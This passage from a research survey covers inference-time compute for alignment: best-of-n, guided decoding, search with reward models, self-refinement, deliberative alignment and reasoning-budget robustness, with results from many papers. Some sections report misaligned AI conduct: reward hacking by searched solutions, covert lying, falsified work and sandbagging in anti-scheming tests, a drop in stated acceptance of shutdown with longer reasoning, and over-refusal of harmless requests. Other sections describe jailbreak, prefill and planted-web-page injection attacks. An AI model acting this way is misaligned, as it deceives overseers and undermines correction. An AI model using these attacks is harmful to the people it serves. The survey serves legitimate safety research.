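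Developers therefore train a network to estimate the value. In one method that Mudgal and colleagues tested, the reference model writes many answers, a reward model scores them, and the network learns to predict each answer's final score from its unfinished versions. In another, the network learns to match its estimate at each point to its average estimate one token later.

Mudgal and colleagues also proposed a block-by-block version. The model writes *K* continuations of, say, 32 tokens each, the value function scores them, and the best one is added to the answer before the process repeats. With *K* = 6 and a 128-token answer, the model generates as many tokens as it would for best-of-6, but selection happens four times instead of once. Each selection adds to the KL divergence, whose upper bound is the best-of-*K* formula multiplied by the number of blocks. In this example the bound is about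 3.8, compared with 2.9 for best-of-50.

In the first experiment, with a small version of Google's PaLM 2, the reward was the length of the answer, which a program can measure exactly. Block-by-block decoding with *K* = 6 achieved about the same length and divergence as best-of-50. In the second experiment, which rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness, choosing blocks helped substantially and adjusting single tokens helped little, but neither matched best-of-*K*. The value functions agreed with human preferences on about 63% of test pairs of finished answers, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them. The value function that learned from its own estimates one token later also worked on larger PaLM 2 models without retraining, so a company may be able to change its language model and keep the scorer.

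The method can also combine scorers. Steering towards helpfulness and harmlessness made the answers longer, so Mudgal and colleagues added a length scorer with a negative weight. Length returned to normal, but the win rate fell, which suggests that some of the gain had come from longer answers.

Early rejection is the simplest way to save compute with partial scores. Sixteen answers of 500 tokens take 8,000 tokens. If the company stops twelve of them after 100 tokens and finishes the other four, the total falls to 3,200. However, the scorer may reject an answer that would have given its warning in the last paragraph.

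### Beam search, tree search and step scores

Block-by-block decoding has no way back from a bad block, since it keeps only one unfinished answer. Beam search keeps several. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, used this version on mathematics problems:

1. Generate *N* possible first steps of a solution, for example 16.
2. Score each one.
3. Keep the best *N*/*M*. With *M* = 4, that is four.
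4. Generate *M* next steps from each survivor, which brings the number back to *N*, and return to step 2 until the solutions are complete.

Lookahead search judges a step by having the model write *k* more steps and scoring the result, which takes *k* + 1 times the compute. Monte Carlo tree search repeatedly picks a promising partial answer, adds a step and completes the answer. It records the final score at every step along the path, so it can return to a branch it had explored less.

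Search was already central to game-playing programs. IBM's Deep Blue examined over 100 million chess positions per second (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, 2025). AlphaGo examined far fewer positions in Go because it used one network to propose moves and another to estimate who was winning. The rules of Go determine who won, but a chatbot's finished answer usually has to be judged by a scorer that can make mistakes.

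Searching through partial solutions requires a process reward model, which scores individual steps, rather than an outcome reward model, which scores only whole answers. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step two, a good process model can reject it at that step, while an outcome model can reject it only after all ten steps are written. The hard part of training a process model is getting labels for the steps. Snell and colleagues first tried a set of human judgements on steps that GPT-4 had written, but the resulting scorer was easy to exploit, even with best-of-n. They then had their own model finish the solution many times from each step and used the share of correct endings as the label, which makes the trained process reward model a value function. For example, if 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the step's label is 0.75.

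The tests used a PaLM 2 model on 500 competition problems, with up to 256 samples per problem. Beam search clearly beat best-of-n at small budgets but often fell behind at large ones, and lookahead search generally did worst for the compute it used. Some of the solutions that search selected ended in repetitive, empty steps, and others were only one or two steps long, both signs of reward hacking.

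The best method depended on the difficulty of the problem. On the easiest two-fifths of problems, beam search got worse as the budget grew. On the next two-fifths it consistently beat best-of-n, and on the hardest fifth no method helped much. By choosing a method for each difficulty level, Snell and colleagues nearly matched best-of-64 with 16 samples. But they estimated difficulty from 2,048 samples per problem and didn't count those samples in the budget. To get the fourfold saving, a company would need a way to estimate difficulty with much less compute.

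### What later work found about search

In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested several kinds of search on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and its matching process reward model. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7%, beam search 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. The differences were not statistically significant, but search generated considerably more tokens.

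At least one of the eight sampled solutions was correct 79.8% of the time, so the scorer was missing correct solutions the model had already generated. Its scores were also less reliable early in a solution, as their correlation with correctness was about 0.5 near the end but 0.37 ten steps earlier. Beam search has to act on these early scores, whereas best-of-n can use only the late ones.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derived a limit on how many candidates a search should compare at once. They assume that one candidate is good, that the others are equally bad, and that the scorer adds random noise to each. With enough bad candidates, one of them is likely to get a lucky score that beats the good one. If Δ is the true difference in quality and σ the size of the noise, the largest useful number of candidates is about

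$$\hat n = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The limit is two or three candidates when Δ/σ is 1, eight when it is 2, and 91 when it is 3, so a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much wider search. The limit is conservative because real batches often contain more than one good candidate.

They tested this on 5,975 reasoning questions with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One scorer was the model's own confidence in its text, which takes little compute but is noisy. With this scorer, widening the beam from one to four left Qwen's accuracy flat and lowered Llama's by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9. With a trained process reward model, accuracy rose by 3.4 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Llama and 8.9 for Mistral. The experiment stopped at a width of four because a single run on one subject took about a week on one GPU, so it never reached the point where the better scorer should start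 to fail. These gains are also relative to a single answer, whereas Cinquin and colleagues compared search with best-of-8, a harder test, so the two results are compatible.

More recent work also suggests that the scorer matters. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) kept the language model and beam width fixed and changed only how the scorer was trained. At the widest beam, the best scorer beat one trained only on final results by 4.9% on both mathematics tests. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, names compute and reward quality as the two main bottlenecks. Another survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), describes scorers for tool calls and for the actions of AI agents. Search is riskier there because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

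### How small errors grow, and how answers become alike

Guided decoding uses the value function at every step, so small errors can accumulate. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with a model that writes strings of the letters a, b and c, each equally likely. The aim is to avoid c and change nothing else, so a and b should each appear half the time. If the estimated value is exactly right except that it is 10% too high whenever the last letter is a, guided decoding still avoids c but picks a about 52.4% of the time. This is hard to notice in a string of 100 letters. In strings of 10,000 letters, the typical count of a's is 5,238 instead of 5,000, and the guided strings barely overlap with the intended ones.

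The errors in this example multiply a token's weight directly. The guided decoding rule first divides the value by β, so strong steering amplifies small errors. With β = 0.1, overestimating a value by 0.01 raises the token's weight by about 10%.

The proposed remedy, a method called VGB, can delete tokens as well as add them. At each step, it either adds a token, weighted by the reference probability times the estimated value of the resulting partial answer, or deletes the last token, weighted by the estimated value of the current partial answer. VGB is more likely to enter an overrated partial answer but also more likely to back out of it, and the two effects cancel. If the scores of finished answers are exact, the method provably reaches the right mix of answers even when the values along the way are off by a constant factor. However, it is slower, because the number of steps in a run grows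 roughly with the square of the answer's length.

The experiments were small. When the task was to complete strings of brackets, no setting of either rival method was both more accurate and more varied than VGB. When a 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote tests for a Python function, VGB and ordinary guided decoding produced nearly the same share of distinct outputs (37.4% and 37.0%).

Beam search loses variety for another reason. When it keeps four of sixteen partial answers, all four may share the same opening, and a few rounds later every candidate may have the same first paragraph. If that paragraph contains a mistake, widening the beam afterwards only produces more answers that contain it. Best-of-n avoids this because it generates each answer from scratch.

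### Search aimed at safety

Most of this research is about mathematics, where a program can check the result. Ji and colleagues applied beam search to safety in a system called InferenceGuard. Each answer starts with a safety allowance, which penalties from a cost model reduce as the text grows. An answer that uses up its allowance gets the worst possible score. In each round, the system draws 128 continuations of 32 tokens and keeps the best quarter. If none is safe, it tries again and blocks the tokens that the failed attempts used in the same positions. An optional critic network with 0.7 billion parameters uses the language model's internal activity to predict whether the allowance will last.

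The table shows the share of answers that broke the safety limit and the average time per answer.

| Method | Alpaca-7B | Time | Beaver-7B-v3 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70.5% | 1.1 s | 24.1% | 1.2 s |
| Best-of-200 with veto | 39.9% | 58 s | 2.2% | 58 s |
| Beam search with veto | 41.1% | 39 s | 2.6% | 39 s |
| InferenceGuard without critic | 11.9% | 65 s | 0.3% | 39 s |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 9.0% | 71 s | 0% | 39 s |

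Ordinary beam search was faster than best-of-200 but no safer. On Alpaca, the big improvement came with InferenceGuard's retries, which force the search to try something different. The critic added about three points. The full system took about 65 times as long on that model as generating a single answer.

The "almost surely safe" in the paper's title refers to a theorem about an ideal search. If every violation has infinite cost and some way of answering has finite cost, then the best way of answering has no violations. The 9% on Alpaca shows how far a real search can fall short. The theorem also relies on the cost model to determine what is unsafe. The same cost model guided the search and counted the violations, so any harmful text it misses would count as safe in the results. Useless answers can also score well on the cost model. A method that chose each token using only the language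 model's probabilities and the cost model kept 98.4% of Beaver's answers within the limit, but their average helpfulness score fell from 5.83 to 0.01.

*Saffron-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested search against attacks in which the attacker writes the first few words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. It used Llama 3 8B as the language model and Llama Guard 3 1B, a small safety classifier, as the scorer. All the defences had the same compute budget. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on two sets of harmful requests.

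| Defence | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-n | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Saffron-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

The two standard search methods did worse than best-of-n, mainly because they call the scorer more often. Best-of-n scores each answer once, while a tree search scores every candidate at every step. When Qiu and colleagues doubled the number of branches in beam search from two to four, the attack success rate fell from 78% to 56%, but compute rose from 122 to 320 trillion FLOP per answer. Even a classifier one-eighth the size of the language model uses a lot of compute when a search calls it this often.

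Saffron-1 uses a scorer that rates every possible next token in a single call. Qiu and colleagues trained the scorer to imitate Llama Guard on 4 million examples, and they forbid tokens that never appeared in the training text because their scores would be arbitrary. Saffron-1 reduced the attack success rate to about 40% with 60 trillion FLOP, while the best alternative needed about 190 trillion to reach the same rate. By the 2*N* rule, writing a 32-token answer with this model takes about 0.5 trillion FLOP, so even Saffron-1 uses more than a hundred times as much compute as ordinary generation.

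With the defence, two in five attacks on the harder set still succeed. The answers were also at most 32 tokens long, and a longer answer has more chances to turn harmful. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the defence works only for closed models, since anyone who downloads the weights can run them without it.

Safer answers don't always require more compute. *SafeDepth* (2026) lets some tokens skip some of the model's layers, taking safety into account when choosing which to skip, and involves no search. On a set of attack prompts, 30% of its responses were unsafe, compared with 42% for an earlier layer-skipping method, and it used 24.5% less compute. It also wrongly refused 4% of harmless requests, compared with 12%.

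Search can also be used to look for harmful answers. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tree search that repeatedly extends the most promising partial answer to find answers that a safety checker marks as harmful. The search adds up the reference model's probabilities for the harmful branches it finds. If the checker is right, the total is a lower bound on the chance of a harmful answer, because the search may have missed other branches. A tester could use this method to find an answer that appears once in a million samples, which ordinary sampling would almost certainly miss. An attacker who can see the model's token probabilities could run the same search.

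## Self-refinement and longer reasoning

Reranking and search usually rely on a separate scorer to find weak answers. In self-refinement, the language model does that job itself. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, set out the best-known version:

1. Give the model the question and keep its answer as the first draft.
2. Give the same model the question and the draft, and ask for a critique. A good critique points to a particular phrase and names a change to make.
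3. Check the stopping rule. This can be a fixed number of rounds (Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four) or a signal in the critique, such as a high enough score. If the rule is met, return the current draft.
4. Otherwise, give the model the question with all the drafts and critiques so far, ask for a new draft, and go back to step 2.

For the painkiller question, the critique might say that the draft doesn't mention other medicines, and the second draft would then add the warning.

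Including the earlier drafts helps the model avoid repeating a mistake, but the model then has more to read in each round. Suppose the question is 50 tokens long, each draft is 500 and each critique is 200, not counting the instructions for each step.

| Stage | Tokens read | Tokens written | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 50 | 500 | 550 |
| Round 1 | 1,300 | 700 | 2,550 |
| Round 2 | 2,000 | 700 | 5,250 |
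| Round 3 | 2,700 | 700 | 8,650 |
| Round 4 | 3,400 | 700 | 12,750 |

Four rounds process 23 times as many tokens as the first draft alone. A company can avoid much of the repeated reading by storing the model's computations for text it has already processed, but the model still has to write 3,300 tokens instead of 500. The rounds also have to run one after another, whereas best-of-n samples can run at the same time. Even a draft that needs no changes requires an extra critique.

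Madaan and colleagues tested the loop on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and reported an average improvement of about 20 percentage points. These are some of GPT-4's scores:

| Task | First draft | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting text to reverse its sentiment | 3.8% | 36.2% |
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Making code faster | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| Writing a sentence that includes up to 30 given concepts | 15.0% | 45.0% |
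| Solving school mathematics problems | 92.9% | 93.1% |

The two conversation scores add up to 100% because they are the two versions' shares of a vote. The refined reply won about three votes in four, so the 49-point gap between the scores shows a clear preference, not a rise in accuracy.

Most of the improvement came in the first round. Averaged over the three models, the score for including the given concepts rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and then 49.7. Each round took more compute than the one before and gained less. Specific critiques also helped. On reversing sentiment, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific critiques, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none.

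Performance on mathematics barely improved because the model couldn't find its own errors. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's critique was that everything looked good. When an outside source indicated whether the model's answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

### Why models often failed to correct themselves

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked at this weakness more closely in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. (This is not the Huang who studied best-of-n.) They asked models to review their answers and try again, with no outside information about whether the first answer was right. The table shows accuracy in percent on school mathematics and on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

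| Model | Mathematics: first answer | After two rounds | Everyday knowledge: first answer | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 36.5 |

GPT-4-Turbo's losses are small. Each of its tests had only 200 questions, so a one-point drop is two questions, and its mathematics score ended only half a point lower when the review request was worded differently. The weaker models' scores fell by far too much to be noise. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking a model to review its answer can itself push it to choose another one, especially when the wrong options look plausible.

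Some arithmetic shows why good models have trouble gaining from this kind of review. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *p* the chance that a review spoils a right answer and *q* the chance that it fixes a wrong one. Accuracy after the review is

$$a(1-p) + (1-a)\,q$$

which is higher than *a* only if

$$\frac{q}{p} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

GPT-4 starts with 95.5% of its answers right, so a review has to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. The painkiller answers are much easier to improve because only 20% of first drafts include the warning. A review helps there if it adds missing warnings at more than a quarter of the rate at which it deletes existing ones. Checking for a warning is also easier than checking a proof.

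Earlier researchers had reported large gains from self-correction on the same tests, and Huang and colleagues traced these to three causes. The first was that some experiments used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so self-correction could never change a right answer to a wrong one. With that help, GPT-3.5 went from 75.8% to 89.7% on the everyday-knowledge questions. Random guessing would have done nearly as well. Each question has five options, so replacing each wrong answer with a random untried option, up to twice, would have raised the score to 87.9%.

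Another cause was an unequal comparison. When three copies of a model criticised one another's answers for two rounds, they produced nine responses and scored 83.0% on school mathematics, while a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

The last cause was a poor first prompt. On the task of including given concepts in a sentence, the critique stage of *Self-Refine* gave the model clearer instructions than the first prompt had. Huang and colleagues put those instructions into the first prompt and got 81.8% before any refinement. Refinement then lowered the score to 75.1%, using seven calls to the model instead of one.

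Developers have since replaced all of these models several times, and newer ones correct themselves differently. A reasoning model can notice and fix an error partway through its hidden reasoning, before the user sees anything and without a separate request for a critique. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of a range of open-weight models and found that the models often recovered within the same answer. This included models with no special training in long reasoning, so Silver and colleagues suggest that such training amplifies an existing ability. However, a planted error may be easier to catch than a natural one, since it is often something the model was unlikely to write.

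The 2023 percentages are therefore a poor guide to current models. But the break-even condition still applies to any review, and outside feedback, such as the result of running code, still has an advantage.

### Reasoning over a written policy

Mathematics has correct answers to check against, but safety usually depends on a policy. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to make a model reason about such a policy before it answers. OpenAI used it for its o-series reasoning models, starting with o1. Training has four stages:

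1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant part of the safety policy in the system prompt and have the model answer safety-related requests, so that its reasoning refers to the policy. A reward model that can see the policy filters out poor examples.
3. Delete the policy from the prompts and train the model to reproduce the reasoning and answers anyway. This teaches the model both the content of the policy and how to apply it.
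4. Use reinforcement learning, with a reward model that can see the policy, to improve the reasoning further.

At run time the policy isn't in the prompt, so the model has to recall it. In OpenAI's example, a simple cipher disguised a user's request for help in evading the police. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the message, identified the attempt to trick it and went over the policy on illegal behaviour. It then refused.

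Earlier methods used written principles differently. In Constitutional AI, an AI judges answers by a list of principles to help produce the training labels, but the model being trained is never given the principles. In *Self-Refine*, the model reasons at run time, but it follows a fixed path rather than a learned policy.

Teaching a model the policy during training removes the need to include it in the prompt for every request, but a developer that changes the policy has to retrain the model or put the new text in the prompt.

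OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and also refused fewer harmless requests. Improving on both is a good sign, because a model can easily improve on one by getting worse on the other. But o1 differed from these models in its general training, its safety training and its use of reasoning, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

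Even when a model cites a policy in its reasoning, the policy may not have caused the refusal. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) points to a growing literature showing that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the computation behind its answer.

### What training taught and what run time adds

Researchers can separate the two with ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a method to see what it contributed. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) ablated the training stages in *Deliberative Alignment: Reasoning Enables Safer Language Models* and found that learning from worked examples gave the model a strong starting tendency to reason about safety, which reinforcement learning then refined. Both effects come from training, and reasoning at run time gives the model an opportunity to use what it learned.

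Showing a model the rules only at run time seems to work less well. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026), listing explicit rules led models to match requests against the list. They became less responsive to harmless requests and stayed vulnerable to dangerous ones that the list didn't mention. Training models to reason with example cases reduced both problems. A list of rules in a system prompt is therefore a weak substitute for safety training, even if the model can reason about them at length.

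To test whether safety training needs reasoning, *ThinkSafe* (2026) deleted the reasoning from the refusals in its training data but kept it for harmless requests. The results varied by model. For Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, the average on safety tests (lower is better) improved from 29.6% to 27.0%, while the average on reasoning tests fell from 44.0% to 42.0%. Both changes are small, but at least for this model, including reasoning in the refusals did not improve safety.

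Safety training also leaves some of the old behaviour in place. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces unsafe behaviour in safety-trained models to the base model they started from, and uses this to improve safety at inference time. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* describes training OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about a policy against covert actions such as lying, falsifying work and deliberately underperforming. Across 26 kinds of test unlike the training tasks, covert actions became much less frequent but didn't disappear. Part of the drop probably came from the models recognising that they were being tested, and later training for capability undid some of the benefit.

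The reverse experiment keeps the weights fixed and varies only the amount of reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra inference compute made models more robust to attack, but helped most when training had already made them robust, so the effects of training and reasoning don't simply add up. The proposed explanation is that reasoning can combine familiar pieces in new ways, and so works better when the parts of an attack resemble the training data. If so, a company can get more robustness from the same inference compute by first training the model a little on attacks.

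### Robustness as the reasoning budget grows

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) ran the most extensive experiment of this kind in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, using OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied how much the models reasoned and how much effort the attacker put in, and measured how often attacks succeeded. They gave the models no extra training against these attacks and, except in the image tests, no special defensive prompt.

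Most of the tests clearly defined success. In one set, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker succeeded if the model answered 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In another test, a web page contained the answer to a question and planted instructions to output a particular word. The attacks ranged from long lists of misleading examples to attempts by an automated attacker that learned from its failures.

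On the mathematics problems, the success rate of attacks that used misleading examples tended towards zero as the model reasoned more, for any fixed amount of attacker effort. Instructions planted on the web page also stopped working in most settings. More reasoning helped even against attacks optimised with access to the model's internals, though with enough optimisation these attacks still succeeded at the reasoning levels tested.

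By contrast, Zaremba and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with more pre-training compute tended to be less robust on jailbreak benchmarks.

The results were mixed for requests that could cause real harm. As the models reasoned more, they became more robust almost steadily against 35 known jailbreaks applied to 60 prohibited requests. But when the automated attacker could rewrite the requests freely, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. It often removed the harmful intent and asked for general information on the same subject. OpenAI's policies might allow an answer to the new request, but the grader still counted that answer as a successful attack because it was relevant to the original request. Zaremba and colleagues therefore attribute the result to the mismatch between grader and policy rather than a failure of robustness. That is a fair account of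 the experiment, but an attacker may still get useful information by asking a permitted question.

The researchers also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five reasoning levels without knowing which level they faced. The attackers found 20 successful prompts for each level, and the researchers then tried each level's prompts on the other four.

| Reasoning level | Prompts from other levels that worked | Average attempts per success |
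|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

People could break the model at every level, but it took about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. Level 3 already gave most of the benefit against reused prompts, since the difference between 21% and 19% is only about two prompts out of 80.

Attackers can also try to make a model reason less. One such prompt worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A company can watch for this, because software can easily flag unusually short reasoning.

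Zaremba and colleagues studied their own company's models. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar benefits in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, when they controlled how long the models reasoned. However, they also found that more reasoning consistently makes a model less robust if the attacker can access the reasoning as well as the final answer.

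Suppose, for example, that each 100-token stretch of reasoning has a 0.1% chance of containing something harmful, and that the model always leaves it out of the final answer. The chance that at least one stretch is harmful is 1% with 1,000 tokens of reasoning and 18% with 20,000. The final answer is equally safe in both cases, but anyone who can read the reasoning is much more likely to find something harmful in the longer version. This gives developers a reason to hide the reasoning, but *The Inference Gap* points out that hiding it makes a model harder to audit.

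### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks where longer reasoning does harm. They tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team in two ways. In the controlled tests, they asked for different amounts of reasoning. In the natural tests, they let each model choose how much to reason, collected five answers to every question and ranked them by length.

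One task was trivial counting with distractions, where the right answer was always two. For example, the model would read that someone has an apple and an orange, then read some irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and then be asked how many fruits the person has.

| Task | Model | Type of test | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant mathematics | Claude Opus 4 | Controlled | nearly 100% | 85–90% |
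| Counting, with irrelevant code | Claude Opus 4 | Controlled | nearly 100% | about 80% |
| Counting, with five pieces of irrelevant mathematics | DeepSeek R1 | Natural | 70% | 30% |

The R1 result is the most dramatic, but it is also the weakest evidence that longer reasoning caused the decline. A run that gets confused early may become long because it is confused, and R1 showed no such decline in the controlled test. Opus 4 declined in both the controlled and uncontrolled tests, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning was the cause. OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning in the controlled test with irrelevant code.

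In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted little. Giving the model a few examples of real students with their grades largely corrected this.

On logic puzzles, models often tested too many possibilities and doubted correct deductions during their longest stretches of reasoning. This resembles the failed self-correction of 2023, but it happened within a single answer. On standard arithmetic tests, however, accuracy stayed high as reasoning got longer, so these failures are not typical.

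Gema and colleagues also tested models on 15 sets of questions about attitudes relevant to AI safety. In one set, they asked models how they felt about being shut down, for instance because a better assistant was available. As reasoning grew longer, the share of answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for o3, and stayed at about 71–72% for R1. Most results on the other sets were flat or noisy, but as soon as reasoning was switched on, several models gave less desirable answers to some questions about accepting changes to their goals.

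The drop for Sonnet 4 is large, but few of the many other combinations of model and question set showed a clear trend. The drop also concerns what the model wrote about being shut down, not whether it would resist. Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any preference when it reasoned only a little, but with more reasoning it described a subtle reluctance and questioned whether this was genuine. A developer may well dislike that change, but it isn't obviously a move towards dangerous behaviour.

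There is some evidence that reasoning can also make models less safe on ordinary safety tests. *ThinkSafe* cites an earlier study, *SafeChain*, in which suppressing a model's reasoning at inference could make it safer. A reasoning model trained mainly on mathematics and code may have learned to think hard about how to complete a request without considering whether it should.

### Better behaviour or only better answers

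Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a model to respond safely under attack. The model must separate its instructions from untrusted text, a policy must cover the situation, the model must know that policy, and it must apply the policy to a case unlike those in its training. They say their evidence that extra reasoning helps concerns only the last condition.

This fits most of the evidence from other researchers. More reasoning should improve alignment quality when the rule is clear, the model has learned it, and the model would otherwise fail to apply it to an unfamiliar request. Suppose a developer has taught a model to mention other medicines whenever it discusses painkillers, but the model sometimes omits them when a question is long or oddly worded. Extra reasoning gives it more chances to apply the rule. If nobody has taught it such a rule, it may use the extra reasoning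 to work out the correct doses, which would make the answer more accurate but no more cautious.

Extra reasoning can also make a model better at doing what an attacker wants. In some of the mathematics tests, attacks succeeded more often as reasoning first increased, and less often only as it increased further. Zaremba and colleagues think this is because the attacker wanted the correct answer plus one, which the model can't give until it can solve the problem. Eventually the model reasoned enough to ignore the attacker. If the model's policy doesn't cover a harmful request, there may be no such turning point, and more reasoning would make the model's help more competent.

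## What the extra compute costs and when training is cheaper

Every method described so far uses more compute per answer, but in different ways. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), which treats training and repeated sampling as one compute budget, sorts the methods into parallel scaling (many independent answers), sequential scaling (one answer improved in steps) and internal scaling (a model that adjusts how long it reasons). A company can speed up parallel scaling by using more machines, but not sequential scaling, where each step needs the result of the one before.

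| Method | Model calls | Scorer calls | Delay | Runs in parallel? | Gain as the budget grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* | *n* full answers | *n* | About one answer, plus scoring | Yes | Large at first, then small; can fall if the scorer is flawed |
| Guided decoding, token by token | One answer | At least one per token | Every token is slower | No | Depends on steering strength, not on a number of samples |
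| Beam search, *N* candidates over *S* steps | *N* × *S* short continuations | *N* × *S* | A pause for scoring at each step | Only within a step | Best at small budgets; often behind best-of-*n* at large ones |
| Self-refinement, *r* rounds | 2*r* + 1 | None | 2*r* + 1 calls in a row | No | Mostly in the first round; can fall on reasoning tasks |
| Longer reasoning | One longer answer | None | Grows with the reasoning | No | Often rises; falls on some tasks |

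Choosing *n* also takes resources, because a company first needs some answers of known quality. The method in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) saves compute by reusing one pool of answers to assess every candidate value of *n*.

### Methods measured side by side

Direct comparisons cover only parts of the table. *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n, beam search and majority voting (returning the most common final answer) on the same mathematics problems and GPU. Beam search was the most accurate but used far more tokens and time. With no penalty for using tokens, a program that picked a method for each question reached nearly 50% accuracy at about 40 seconds per question.

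The token counts understate the compute used for scoring, because the scorer had 7 billion parameters and the model only 1.5 billion. By the 2*N* rule, scoring a token takes nearly five times as much arithmetic as writing it. The accuracy result differs from that of Cinquin and colleagues, who found no significant gain from search with a larger model.

For safety, the nearest equivalent is *ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), which uses a small safety-trained model to steer the first few tokens of a larger model's answer. The method then completes either one continuation or three, and with three a judge picks the safest. The paper compares it with other defences on a version of Llama 3.1 8B without safety training. The table shows the percentage of requests refused.

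| Defence | Harmful requests (HarmBench) | Harmful requests (AdvBench) | Harmless requests (OR-Bench-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 17.5 | 11.0 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 10.2 | 15.6 | 14.7 |
| Fixed opening words for the answer | 82.0 | 97.7 | 23.7 |
| Llama Guard filter on the answer | 98.2 | 99.4 | 34.6 |
| AlignBeam, three continuations | 79.6 | 94.4 | 22.3 |

AlignBeam uses about twice as much compute as ordinary generation with one continuation and about five times as much with three. Chawla and colleagues say one continuation gives about 80% of the safety gain. But in another of their tests, using one continuation and no judge left refusals of harmful requests unchanged or slightly higher, so it isn't clear that the extra continuations add much safety. The fixed opening also led to slightly more refusals of harmful requests than three continuations did, while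 using about as much compute as one. On this model, most of the benefit seems to come from controlling how an answer starts, which needs little compute.

These figures count refusal phrases, not harm prevented, and a defence can score well by refusing too much. On another set of harmless requests, AlignBeam raised the refusal rate from 5.6% to 40%.

Neither experiment includes self-refinement or longer reasoning. No published test seems to compare sampling, search, self-refinement and reasoning on the same safety prompts with equal compute, so the shapes of the gains in the first table come from different models and tasks.

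### Training the gain into the weights

Distillation means training a model to reproduce another system's outputs. A company can distill best-of-16 by training the model to give similar answers at the first attempt. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) found that the obvious method, training on the winning answers, gave a poor trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

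Their alternative uses percentiles. Let *u* be the share of the reference model's answers that score below a given answer. If ties are rare, best-of-n multiplies that answer's probability by about *nu*ⁿ⁻¹. With *n* = 16, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely and a median answer about 2,000 times less likely. To estimate *u*, the company samples and scores a batch of ordinary answers to each training question. It then trains the model to maximise something close to

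$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ln u] - \frac{1}{n-1}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

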